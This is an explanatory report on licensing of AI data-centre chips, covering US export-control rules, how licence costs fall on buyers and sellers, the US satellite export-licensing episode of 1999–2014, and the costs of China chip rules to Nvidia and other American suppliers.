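# Hardware licensing for AI chips: does it slow useful AI work, and who bears the cost?

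## What a hardware licence is and how its costs arise

Hardware licensing means any rule that requires companies to have official permission to sell, move, rent out or run AI chips. An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 (2022) or H200 (2024). The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, has revised those rules repeatedly. Some proposals for preventing AI catastrophes would go much further and require a permit for the largest training runs themselves.

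Critics say that licensing slows useful research, weakens the companies that make the chips and strains relations between countries. Defenders answer that the losses are small, or fall mostly on the people the rules target, or are worth accepting to avoid something far worse. These are partly claims of fact, because when a licence delays a shipment, we can ask who bears the cost and how large it is.

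### Why governments control the chip

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and compute, which is the computing power that trains and runs a model. Data and algorithms travel over the internet and cost almost nothing to copy, but chips are physical goods that have to be shipped. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a report by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, sets out the standard case for governing AI through compute. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, so it is hard to hide. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, and officials can count chips and add up their capacity.

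The supply of data-centre chips also depends on very few companies. According to the report's figures, which date from 2020 to 2023, Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-centre graphics processors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips that contract factories produce for outside customers, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. Chip output is hard to raise quickly, which strongly affects who pays for a licence.

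Counting requires a unit. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), for which Compute Law Blog gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip performs each second, and the bit length is the number of binary digits in each number it handles. The formula includes a 2 because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. Sastry and colleagues list the H100 at 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, the H200 has better memory than the H100 but the same processing performance. IFP calculates that both chips exceed the export-control threshold almost tenfold.

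TPP describes a chip, while the size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

### The forms a licence takes

The most common type of licence requirement depends on destination. An exporter needs permission to ship to a listed country, or to a company with its headquarters in one. Before November 2026 the US list had about 40 countries, by the count in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and shipments to Chinese companies needed a licence wherever in the world they took delivery. How much such a rule hurts depends on the review policy. Most applications fail under a presumption of denial, and most succeed under a presumption of approval. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits. In January 2026 BIS (2026) moved to case-by-case review for buyers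 in China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit, which include the H200.

A licence can instead depend on what the buyer will do with the chips, wherever they go. This is called an end-use control. The current US rule on foreign data centres, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), includes one for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies from China and other restricted countries.

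Whether an exporter needs a licence can also depend on quantity. Under BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), an exporter could send a single end customer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 H100s, without applying for a licence. BIS's notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* described this amount as well below what is needed to train the most advanced models. Few university groups would have come near it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records that the exception ended in November 2026, along with the worldwide licence requirement it belonged to.

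Developers could also need permission for any training run whose planned compute exceeds a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), though this is still only a proposal. The closest US measure was a 2023 executive order that required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, which the White House rescinded in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues wrote that a run of that size would cost at least $100 million, far more than a university laboratory or start-up could afford. However, the inputs in their footnote are for GPT-4, which used one-fifth as much compute. On the same assumptions, a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $520 million.

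Finally, the chip itself could check for a valid licence. Sastry and colleagues describe a version in which a small processor on the chip holds a digitally signed certificate that a regulator renews periodically. If the certificate lapses, the chip stops or slows down. They call this kind of enforcement highly speculative. It is attractive because a paper licence does little after the sale. Export controls assume that someone can check on end users after delivery, notice chips passing through third countries and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

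A government can combine several of these tests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences that depend on the chip's specifications, the buyer, the intended use and the volume, with quotas on what any one buyer may hold.

### One chip, many uses

The strongest objection to hardware licensing holds even if AI is dangerous. A hospital group that trains a model to read scans can buy the same chip as a weapons laboratory that trains one to design pathogens, and nothing in the hardware distinguishes them at the time of sale. A licence that stops the laboratory therefore stops or slows the hospital too. Harmless customers surely far outnumber dangerous ones, so most of the people who have to deal with the licence are not the ones it was meant to stop.

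Some researchers who work on governing compute share this worry. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) call export controls "a blunt instrument" with a high potential for collateral damage, because they restrict sales for legitimate uses. They note that BIS has asked the public for technical ways to block only the use that concerns it, which is linking large numbers of chips to train powerful models with dangerous capabilities. They take this as a sign that the agency would like more targeted controls.

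Sastry and colleagues explain that existing export controls are coarse because governments cannot reliably monitor what happens to exported chips, so they target countries and organisations rather than uses. The results they list include lost scientific research, some of which would have benefited the countries that impose the controls, lower revenue for chipmakers in democracies, and a stronger motive for the targeted country to build its own industry. They warn that naïve or poorly scoped controls carry significant risks of economic harm, lost privacy and concentrated power. They also discuss a sceptic's concern that, as ordinary AI work uses more compute, a fixed threshold that once covered only the largest companies can come to cover a sizeable part of the industry.

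None of these warnings comes with an estimate of the loss. They give good reasons to expect collateral damage and leave its size open.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds a political mechanism, in which controls on a desirable good lead to smuggling, which leads to wider controls. He argues that in about two years the United States went from restricting a narrow range of products for China to a plan that covered large data centres and chip exports in every country. Although Ball is a critic of the controls, he thinks they worked reasonably well against Chinese developers and may have been worthwhile.

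Supporters justify these costs largely by the need to act before harm occurs. Regulators typically impose penalties afterwards. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the report's authors, think this is adequate for many problems with AI. They would use controls on compute for harms so large that nobody could pay compensation for them. Sastry and colleagues argue that waiting until a developer releases the model is too late in such cases, because a trained model runs on relatively few chips and thieves can copy it, after which no regulator could find every copy.

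They would also limit the damage by exempting consumer hardware. By their estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Nearly all computing would therefore be exempt, but these figures don't show how much AI research would be, since a good deal of it runs on data-centre chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about 200 times fewer than GPT-4. A licence with a high training threshold would not cover such a project, but a licence based on the chips' destination would still delay their delivery.

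The tolerable cost depends on how large the danger is and how much the licence reduces it. People who disagree about these will still disagree about licensing, even with perfect figures for the cost.

### Five channels of cost

Refusing a licence is the most visible way that licensing creates costs. The buyer loses the value of what it would have done with the chip, minus the value of what it can still do with the best alternative, such as an older chip or rented time on a machine elsewhere. Estimates that ignore the alternative are too high.

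Delay costs money even when the licence is granted, because chips become outdated quickly. Heim and colleagues reported that the compute behind notable AI models was doubling about every six months. At that pace, if a laboratory waits six months for a licence, its cluster will be half as large relative to its rivals' training runs as it would have been without the delay.

A company that does not know whether it will get a licence, or whether the rule will change next year, puts off construction, power contracts and hiring before it applies. Approval rates do not capture this delay, because it can happen even if officials approve every application. Uncertainty can also affect chips already installed. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data centre may need fresh authorisation when it starts serving different customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced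 Computing* (2026).

Some compliance costs are largely fixed, whatever the size of the order. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, to qualify for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule, an applicant must report its shipments to American users and certify, with supporting data, that those users' orders will not suffer. To take an invented figure, if lawyers, customer checks and record-keeping cost $100,000, they add $10 per chip to an order of 10,000 and $5,000 per chip to an order of 20. Whatever the actual amount, fixed costs weigh most on small buyers and small sellers.

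Licensing can also lead buyers to switch to a supplier beyond the licensing country's reach, or to help create one. The established supplier loses the sale and may not get the customer back when the rule changes. The government loses control too, since its licence applies only to chips it can reach. Ball calls a rival Chinese supply of advanced chips inevitable and expects compute controls to stop working as a tool of foreign policy once it exists. Sastry and colleagues see the same incentive to build a rival supply but describe the task as incredibly challenging. How long it takes matters a great deal, because it could determine whether a control works for three years or fifteen.

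Lost revenue overstates what a supplier loses when licences are refused or buyers switch to other suppliers. A supplier that does not make a chip also saves the cost of making it, so it loses only the profit, and only if no one else buys instead.

### Who ends up paying

The company that applies for a licence does not necessarily bear the cost. Economists call the final distribution of a cost its incidence. They developed the theory for taxes, but it also applies to any licence that adds an expense to each chip sold.

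It turns on two elasticities. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price to the buyer rises by 1%. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the amount the seller receives drops by 1%. Say that the licence adds a cost *t* per chip. The buyer's outlay rises by *b* and the seller's receipts fall by *s*, with *b* + *s* = *t*. Buyers cut back in proportion to demand elasticity × *b*, and sellers in proportion to supply elasticity × *s*. Since every chip sold is a chip bought, the two cuts must match:

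demand elasticity × *b* = supply elasticity × *s*

Replacing *s* with *t* − *b* and rearranging gives

buyer's share = *b* / *t* = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

In words, whoever can walk away more easily pays less.

The elasticities in this example are illustrative, not measurements of the chip market. Suppose a licence costs $1,000 a chip and the elasticity of demand is 1.5. If the licence applies worldwide and supply is tight, with an elasticity of 0.5, the buyer's share of the cost is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5), or 25%. The buyer pays $250 and the chipmaker pays $750, because the chipmaker has nowhere else to sell. If the licence applies only to one small country, the chipmaker can send the same chips elsewhere, so the supply to that country is very elastic, say 20. The local buyer's share is then 20 / (20 + 1.5), or about 93%, which is about $930.

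The two cases do fit together, though. The chips available to one country are those the world makes minus those everyone else buys. If the country's share of world purchases is *w*, and the worldwide elasticities stay at 0.5 and 1.5, the supply elasticity that it faces is

(0.5 + 1.5 × (1 − *w*)) / *w*

This gives 0.5 for the whole world (*w* = 1), 20 for a country with about 9% of purchases, and nearly 200 for a country with 1%, where buyers bear more than 99% of the cost. The smaller the market, the larger the share of the cost its own buyers bear, even when the rule is meant to stop someone else.

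The formula assumes competing sellers and a price that is free to move. Nvidia's position is closer to a monopoly, and a textbook monopolist with constant production costs and a straight-line demand curve passes on exactly half of any added cost. Where customers queue for chips, they may bear part of the burden as a longer wait. The formula also doesn't cover refusal, since without a sale there is no cost to split, or fixed costs, which mainly affect whether a small buyer enters the market at all. The buyer is often a middleman, such as a cloud company, which will recover some of the added cost from the researchers who rent its chips. How much it recovers depends on how easily those researchers can go elsewhere.

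### Where the refused chip goes

When supply is tight, a chip that one buyer cannot have goes to another, which is called reallocation. IFP applies the idea to Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. If supply is constrained, making Hoppers for China means making fewer of the newer Blackwell chips for the United States and its allies, because both generations compete for much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity. BIS evidently takes the possibility seriously, because the January 2026 rule requires applicants to certify that they will not divert manufacturing capacity from American users. That requirement would have little purpose if capacity were plentiful.

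The loss to one buyer can therefore be larger than the loss to AI research as a whole. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and is worth $40,000 to a laboratory that cannot get a licence and $38,000 to the next customer in line. If the next customer buys it instead, the laboratory is $10,000 worse off, the customer is $8,000 better off, and the net loss is $2,000. A survey of only the laboratories that could not get licences would miss the $8,000 gain and so overstate the net loss.

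That conclusion depends on supply being tight. If the manufacturer has idle capacity, a refused order means a chip that nobody makes. If profits from the closed market would have paid for the next factory, supply shrinks later even if every chip is sold today. Dollar values also reflect what buyers can pay, which may be a bad guide to what their work is worth. If a malaria research group loses its chips to an advertising company that would pay almost as much for them, the calculated loss will be very small. Under a worldwide ceiling on the size of training runs, the chips could still go to smaller projects, but no other developer could carry out the run that the first one had to abandon, because the ceiling would bind every owner.

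## Satellite export licences in the United States, 1999–2014

In 1999 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, and in 2014 the government removed most of them from those rules. Officials collected figures on the American industry from before and after the 1999 change, so the episode is a rough test of how strict licensing affects a civilian technology.

### What Congress changed

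The State Department licenses exports of weapons on the United States Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, under looser rules. These goods include AI chips.

The *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory with an industry survey by BIS, describes this history. In 1996 the government moved export licensing for commercial communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department to make exporting easier. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed, engineers from the American manufacturers Loral and Hughes discussed the causes with Chinese engineers. The Defense Department concluded that they had very likely led China to the real fault, and that they had needed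 a licence to do so. Congress returned the satellites and all related equipment to the Munitions List from March 15, 1999.

The law also took away the president's power to reclassify satellites. According to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), this made satellites and their parts the only dual-use goods that the law required officials to treat as weapons. When a foreign company launched an American satellite outside NATO and a few other allied countries, government monitors had to supervise the launch, and the manufacturer had to pay for the monitoring.

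Exporters needed the State Department's approval before discussing technical details with a foreign customer or taking part in a bid. That approval took an average of 52 days in 2003 and 106 days in 2006. Large sales also required notice to Congress, and one prime contractor (a company that sells finished satellites or launches) estimated that the full cycle took six months.

Licensing requirements also applied after a part was sold. A European manufacturer that used one minor American component needed US government permission to send the finished satellite to another country. Under the Commerce Department's rules, it normally would not have needed permission if controlled American content made up less than 25% of the satellite's value.

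Congress restored the president's authority over satellite export controls in early 2013, and SatNews' *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed* (2014) reported the new Commerce rules in May 2014. A few months earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) had described the plan to move communications satellites, less capable Earth-observation satellites and hundreds of thousands of specific parts to Commerce, while military satellites and sixteen critical technologies stayed with State. Many exports to close allies would need no licence. Applications for China would face a policy of denial, so the reform mainly eased trade that the government had never wanted to stop.

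### How far the American share fell

The Air Force Research Laboratory measured the American share of the market in three ways.

| Measure | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% | 21 |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% | 19 |
| Geostationary ones only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% | 10 |

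Geostationary satellites, which stay above a fixed point on the equator, are a better guide than the revenue figure, which looks the most dramatic but includes satellites built for governments. Governments often buy from domestic manufacturers whatever the export rules. Geostationary satellites require a large investment of money and technology, and the laboratory considers them more representative of how well manufacturers compete.

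Even the ten-point fall is hard to attribute to the licence. Satellites take several years from order to launch, so customers had ordered many of those launched in 1999–2001 while Commerce was still in charge. American companies had already lost six of the ten points by then. State licensed these satellites until 1996, so many of those launched in the "before" period, 1994–1998, were probably ordered under State's rules too, and American companies still held 72% of the market. The 1999 law was stricter than the earlier rules, but this suggests that the effect of weapons-style licensing depends heavily on whether buyers have other suppliers.

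The telecoms slump after 2000 is another possible explanation, but it would have lowered the American share only if American manufacturers lost proportionally more sales than foreign ones. The world market, estimated by dividing average American revenue by the American share, was nearly flat, at about $10.5 billion a year before the change and $10 billion in 2002–2006. American revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion a year, while foreign revenue rose from about $3.9 billion to $5.8 billion.

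The boom before the slump matters more. In the late 1990s American companies built most of the satellites for low-orbit networks such as Iridium and Globalstar, which needed many at once. When those orders ended, the American share was bound to drop. Excluding low-orbit satellites reduces the fall from 19 percentage points to 10.

European governments were also investing directly in their satellite manufacturers' commercial work, while American manufacturers received public money indirectly, through military and civil programmes. European companies brought out three new satellite platforms in about five years and were developing a fourth. American companies had introduced none since Boeing's 702 in 1999. The surveyed companies' spending on space research grew by about 8% a year between 2003 and 2006, which suggests that the licence did not cause this gap by reducing exports and therefore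 research.

Exchange rates could distort the comparison through both revenue and prices. A strong euro makes European revenue look larger in dollars, but this effect roughly cancels out because the euro and the currency unit that preceded it averaged about $1.17 in both 1996–1998 and 2002–2006. The effect on prices is harder to rule out. The euro was worth only about 90 cents in 2000 and 2001, when customers were ordering many of the satellites launched over the next few years, so European manufacturers' costs were low in dollars.

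American rockets' share of the international commercial launch market halved, from 40% in 1996–2000 to 20% in 2002–2006, which the laboratory attributes mainly to price competition and the end of the low-orbit networks. An American space business could therefore lose a large share of its market in those years without export licences being a major cause. The licence may account for some of the ten points in geostationary satellites, but the market figures cannot show how many.

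### What companies said they lost

The surveys give more direct evidence. BIS sent a mandatory questionnaire to 274 American space businesses in 2007 and received 202 replies. The respondents reported losing $2.35 billion in sales between 2003 and 2006 because of ITAR licensing, or $588 million a year. This was about 1% of the industry's revenue, most of which was domestic, but equal to about one-sixth of the companies' foreign sales.

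Licence refusals explain little of the loss in sales. The State Department turned down only about 1% of applications, 67 in four years, and the Air Force Research Laboratory attributes the losses mainly to long processing times. Direct compliance costs averaged $49 million a year, less than a tenth of the reported lost sales.

The $588 million a year probably understates lost sales, because it leaves out opportunities that companies never pursued. Sixteen per cent said they had decided not to apply for licences in future. But the figure overstates the harm to the companies, which lost only the profit on those sales, or roughly $150 million a year at an average gross margin of about 25%. The companies also estimated the losses themselves, in a survey that asked how the rules should change, so they had good reason to estimate high.

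BIS repeated the survey on a larger scale for 2009–2012. Of the 3,780 organisations that replied, 995 used the export control system for space products, and 35% of those reported lost sales. They estimated total losses of $988 million to $2 billion over the four years, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. According to figures presented by Chris Nelson, a Commerce Department analyst, the industry's sales outside the United States were about $22 billion over the same period, so the reported losses were 4% to 9% of that. BIS surveyed different organisations and worded the question differently the second time, so the lower ratio does not show that the problem was shrinking. SpaceNews reported that more than 70% of respondents to an Aerospace Industries Association survey had lost sales, twice the rate in the government's survey. The association was campaigning for reform, so this gap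 is a reason to prefer the government's numbers.

### Satellites without American parts

Because one American component could bring a whole satellite under American export controls, foreign manufacturers began to advertise products as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts on the Munitions List. More than a third of the companies in the 2007 survey said this had affected them. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the SED-26 star tracker, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing, was redesigned with French components in place of American ones after a year-long study of ITAR by the European Space Agency. American companies said the agency had paid for the development of competing products and told European companies to find other suppliers.

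In the later survey, 128 organisations told the Bureau of Industry and Security that export controls had helped create foreign competitors. One described a foreign company that developed an ITAR-free version of its satellite so that customers could launch it on a Chinese rocket. Another, a very large company, had set up full production in France to handle all its non-American business.

Much of this is testimony from companies that wanted looser rules, and Europe had its own reasons to want an independent space industry. But redesigning a satellite to remove working parts is expensive, and customers probably would not have paid for it unless using American parts had real drawbacks. The Departments of Defense and State, which had no sales to protect, also accepted that uncertainty over licences had encouraged other countries to build satellites without American suppliers. This is better evidence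 of damage than the market shares, although it doesn't show the total damage.

In principle, the 2014 release offers a second test, because if the licence caused the share to fall, the share should recover without it. Both surveys ended too early to show whether it did. Even if the share didn't recover, the licence could still have caused the fall, since the European components it had encouraged would still be on the market.

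### Prime contractors and component makers

Prime contractors spent the most on compliance, $113 million of the industry's roughly $199 million between 2003 and 2006, but the least relative to their exports. In 2006 compliance cost them 1.1% of their foreign sales, compared with 1.9% for makers of major subsystems and 7.7% for suppliers of simpler components and materials. Fixed costs would produce this pattern. The smallest suppliers also had a larger share of their licence applications refused, about 1.8%.

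Component makers could lose business without applying for a licence, because some American prime contractors responded to foreign competition by buying components abroad. This passed part of the cost to their American suppliers. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AIA backs study that claims export controls have hurt the satellite business* (2008), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also concluded that lower-tier suppliers had suffered especially, because they relied on exports to help cover their research costs. The think tank relied on a survey of more than 200 companies, quite possibly the same one, so its conclusion may not be independent confirmation.

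However, in Nelson's figures, larger companies more commonly named export controls as a threat to their long-term viability. This may be because they export more, and because small companies often leave licensing to their larger customers. Small suppliers were also generally not in financial trouble. Among companies with public accounts, the Air Force rated 77% of component and materials suppliers as low financial risks, against 54% of prime contractors. Domestic demand sustained the suppliers, and no company reported lay-offs caused by export controls between 2003 and 2006. Small exporters bore a heavy burden for each dollar of foreign sales, but most of them sold little abroad.

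Very little of this cost fell on China, the country Congress had in mind. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions and rejected or returned about six of them. The Departments of Defense and State concluded that treating ordinary satellites as weapons brought limited security benefits, since foreign companies sold equivalents. But they thought uncontrolled sales could give countries new to space a basic military capability. They wanted to keep strict controls on China and continue monitoring technical advice to foreign launch companies, the source of the original leak.

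### How far the case applies to AI chips

AI chips are dual-use too, and uncertainty over licences gives their buyers the same reason to look for other suppliers. China is developing substitutes for American AI chips, much as Europe did for American satellite parts.

Satellite buyers already had good alternatives in allied countries, but Nvidia's lead in AI chips has been far larger. While that lead lasts, a buyer who is refused chips suffers more than a satellite customer did, and the supplier is less likely to lose that buyer for good. The mid-1990s, when American companies dominated the satellite market despite State Department licensing, are probably the closer parallel to AI chips.

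Demand for satellites also differs from demand for AI chips. Worldwide revenue from making satellites stayed at around $10 billion a year for a decade, so a manufacturer that lost a contract had few other customers. When AI chips are scarce, a supplier that is refused an export licence can sell the chips to someone else. Satellite companies reported losing one-sixth of their foreign sales, but it would be a mistake to apply that figure to chip exports.

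AI chips also change much faster than satellites. Boeing's 702 was still the newest American satellite platform eight years after its introduction, whereas Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips about every two years. A three-month wait therefore harms a chip buyer more, but a foreign rival also has a harder time catching up. Chip rules can change faster too, because BIS can revise them by regulation, whereas satellites stayed on the Munitions List for fifteen years partly because Congress had written them into law. BIS can therefore correct a mistake sooner, but foreign customers have a harder time knowing whether American supply will last. Similar uncertainty helped drive satellite buyers away.

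## AI chip sales to China and the cost to American suppliers

American satellite makers could only estimate their lost sales, but Nvidia, the company most affected by the China rules, publishes quarterly accounts that make its costs easier to check. The rules cost Nvidia several billion dollars in 2025, yet its research spending rose by more than half over the following year. Ordinary suppliers, which don't have other customers waiting to buy, seem to have suffered more.

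### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rules required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Officials told Nvidia they were imposing the requirement because the chips might go to military users, according to Fox News' *Trump's green light for Nvidia sales to China sparks alarm*. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, so the H800 needed a licence too, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20.

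The H20 has much less processing power than the H100 but keeps fast memory, which matters more for running a trained model than for training one. *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the H100 can be 3.3 to 6.7 times faster, depending on the number format. The H20 still outperformed most AI chips that Chinese factories could make in volume, and it sold very well.

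In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed an export licence. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report On DeepSeek* (2025) describes this as the Trump administration's first new restriction on the company's exports. Nvidia had designed the chip for the Chinese market and had already built or ordered large numbers of it, so it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The government reversed its position in July and granted some licences in August. By then Chinese officials were raising security concerns about the chip, and Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20 sales under those licences.

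President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200. BIS moved to case-by-case review in January, and its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) lists the MI325X, from Nvidia's American rival AMD, alongside the H200.

Applicants must certify that the exports will not cut into American users' supply, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers. The rule also excludes military end users and limits remote access (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*, 2026).

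The government also takes 25% of the proceeds. The chips pass through the United States on their way to China, which lets officials collect the money as an import tariff, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Collecting it as a tariff rather than a fee matters because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge fees for export licences. A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Amo argued that the charge was probably illegal for that reason. It also objected that the revenue would tempt officials to approve more chips than national security justified.

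Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so if the H200 is typical, a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. If Nvidia kept the price the same and paid the whole $25 tariff itself, its gross profit would fall from $75 to $50. It would have little reason to accept that if other customers would buy the same chips at full price, so Chinese buyers probably bear a good part of the tariff. Whoever bears it, that part of the licence's cost is revenue for the US Treasury and should not be counted as a loss to AI research or the economy.

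### How many chips reached China

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. They cover requests and approvals for Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports the totals. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* compares requests with approvals for four of the buyers. The row for other buyers is the total minus those four.

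| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 | 8% |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | 100% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 100% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| All other buyers | about 2.3 million | about 608,000 | 26% |
| Total | 3,444,160 | 879,868 | 26% |

The 26% approval rate is hard to compare with the satellite rules, under which the State Department turned down about 1% of applications, because the 26% is a share of chips rather than applications. Alibaba alone accounts for about a third of the chips that BIS did not approve. The number 75,000 also comes up suspiciously often. Mathur, in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, lists approvals of about that size for Nvidia chips to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and for AMD chips to units of ByteDance and Tencent and to the ride-hailing company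 Didi.

Officials may well have limited approvals to 75,000 chips per supplier and customer. Tencent got everything it asked for, which was exactly two lots of 75,000. If there was such a limit, the approval rate mostly reflects how far each buyer's request exceeded it. Companies that expect rationing also have a reason to ask for more than they need, so the 2.6 million chips without approval are a poor measure of lost sales.

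Very few of the approved chips had reached China by the summer. In May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

Sales of H200s to China then rose from less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July to 2.2%, or $2.4 billion, in the quarter to October. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, that is about 96,000 chips, a small fraction of the number approved. In November Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China, including those with licences, and Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, did not explain why.

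China also restricted these purchases, and first allowed H200 sales in the quarter to July, months after the American rule changed. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, describes reports that Beijing was letting Alibaba, DeepSeek and some other companies buy H200s because they needed more computing power (FDD, 2026). Beijing later withheld approval for large-scale imports, leaving about 600,000 H200s stuck in Hong Kong, according to a November Reuters report relayed by The Vanguard USA. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them.

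The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips may be too high. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, several times the H200 revenue from China that Nvidia has reported, though Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sales. Even a much smaller stockpile would mean that chips approved by the United States were being held until China approved them too.

American licensing is hard to blame for most of the sales that Nvidia missed in 2026. If Beijing would not admit the chips that BIS had approved, approving another two million would have added few sales. Nvidia said that review and licensing took more than half a year, and with a faster process it might have sold more chips while Beijing was willing to take them. Licensing is easier to blame for the losses of April 2025, because the H20 was selling well in China until Washington stopped it.

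### Lost sales and research budgets

Designing a new generation of AI chips costs billions of dollars, no matter how many are sold. Chinese customers used to help pay for that, and the industry argues that without them American companies will have less to spend on research and will design worse chips. The Chinese companies that take over those sales will have more to spend on their own research.

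In *Decoupling Risks* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank funded partly by technology companies, modelled what would happen if American companies lost all their semiconductor sales to China. In the first year, they would lose about $77 billion in sales and cut research spending by about $14 billion, or 24%. The industry would also have more than 80,000 fewer jobs.

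The model covers every kind of chip, including those for phones and cars, so its scenario is far broader than any licence for AI chips. The result also depends on research falling roughly in proportion to sales, and on nobody else buying the chips that China doesn't. Both assumptions fit Nvidia poorly, though they are reasonable for a company with spare capacity and thin profits.

Controls that the government has imposed provide better evidence. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) used supply-chain data to identify American suppliers of Chinese companies that had come under American export controls. They compared these suppliers with other American companies before and after the controls. The affected suppliers lost a total of about $130 billion in stock-market value, relative to what market movements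 would predict. Their bank borrowing, profits and employment also fell.

The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, presumably because they feared those customers would be restricted next or because checking them was too much trouble. The study found no sign that new trading relationships in the United States or friendly countries replaced the lost ones. An American company can therefore lose much more business than the government meant to stop.

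The $130 billion is investors' guess, at the time, of all the future profits these companies would lose. It is not an annual loss, and investors can overreact. New controls also tend to coincide with other bad news about relations with China, which hurts companies that trade there regardless of the licensing rules. The comparison with other firms removes only some of that effect. But employment and borrowing are real outcomes, and they moved in the same direction as share prices. The study is the strongest evidence in this case that export controls harm American suppliers.

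In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on its H20 chips, more than the $4.0 billion it spent on research. Its gross margin was about 61%, and would have been about 71% without the charge. The company also expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter, when its total revenue was $46.7 billion.

Nvidia's research and development spending still grew, reaching $6.3 billion in the quarter to April 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. In the quarter to October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, about twice that of a year before, and its net income was $65.3 billion. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter through dividends and share buybacks, three times its operating expenses, which include research. Nvidia can therefore pay for any research project it thinks worthwhile. If it had sold more chips in China, most of the extra money would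 probably have gone to shareholders.

If research spending fell in proportion to sales, as ITIF assumes, losing the $2.4 billion of H200 revenue would also have a small effect. Nvidia spent 7.7% of its revenue on research in the quarter to April 2026, so the loss would cut its research budget by about $190 million a quarter, or 3%.

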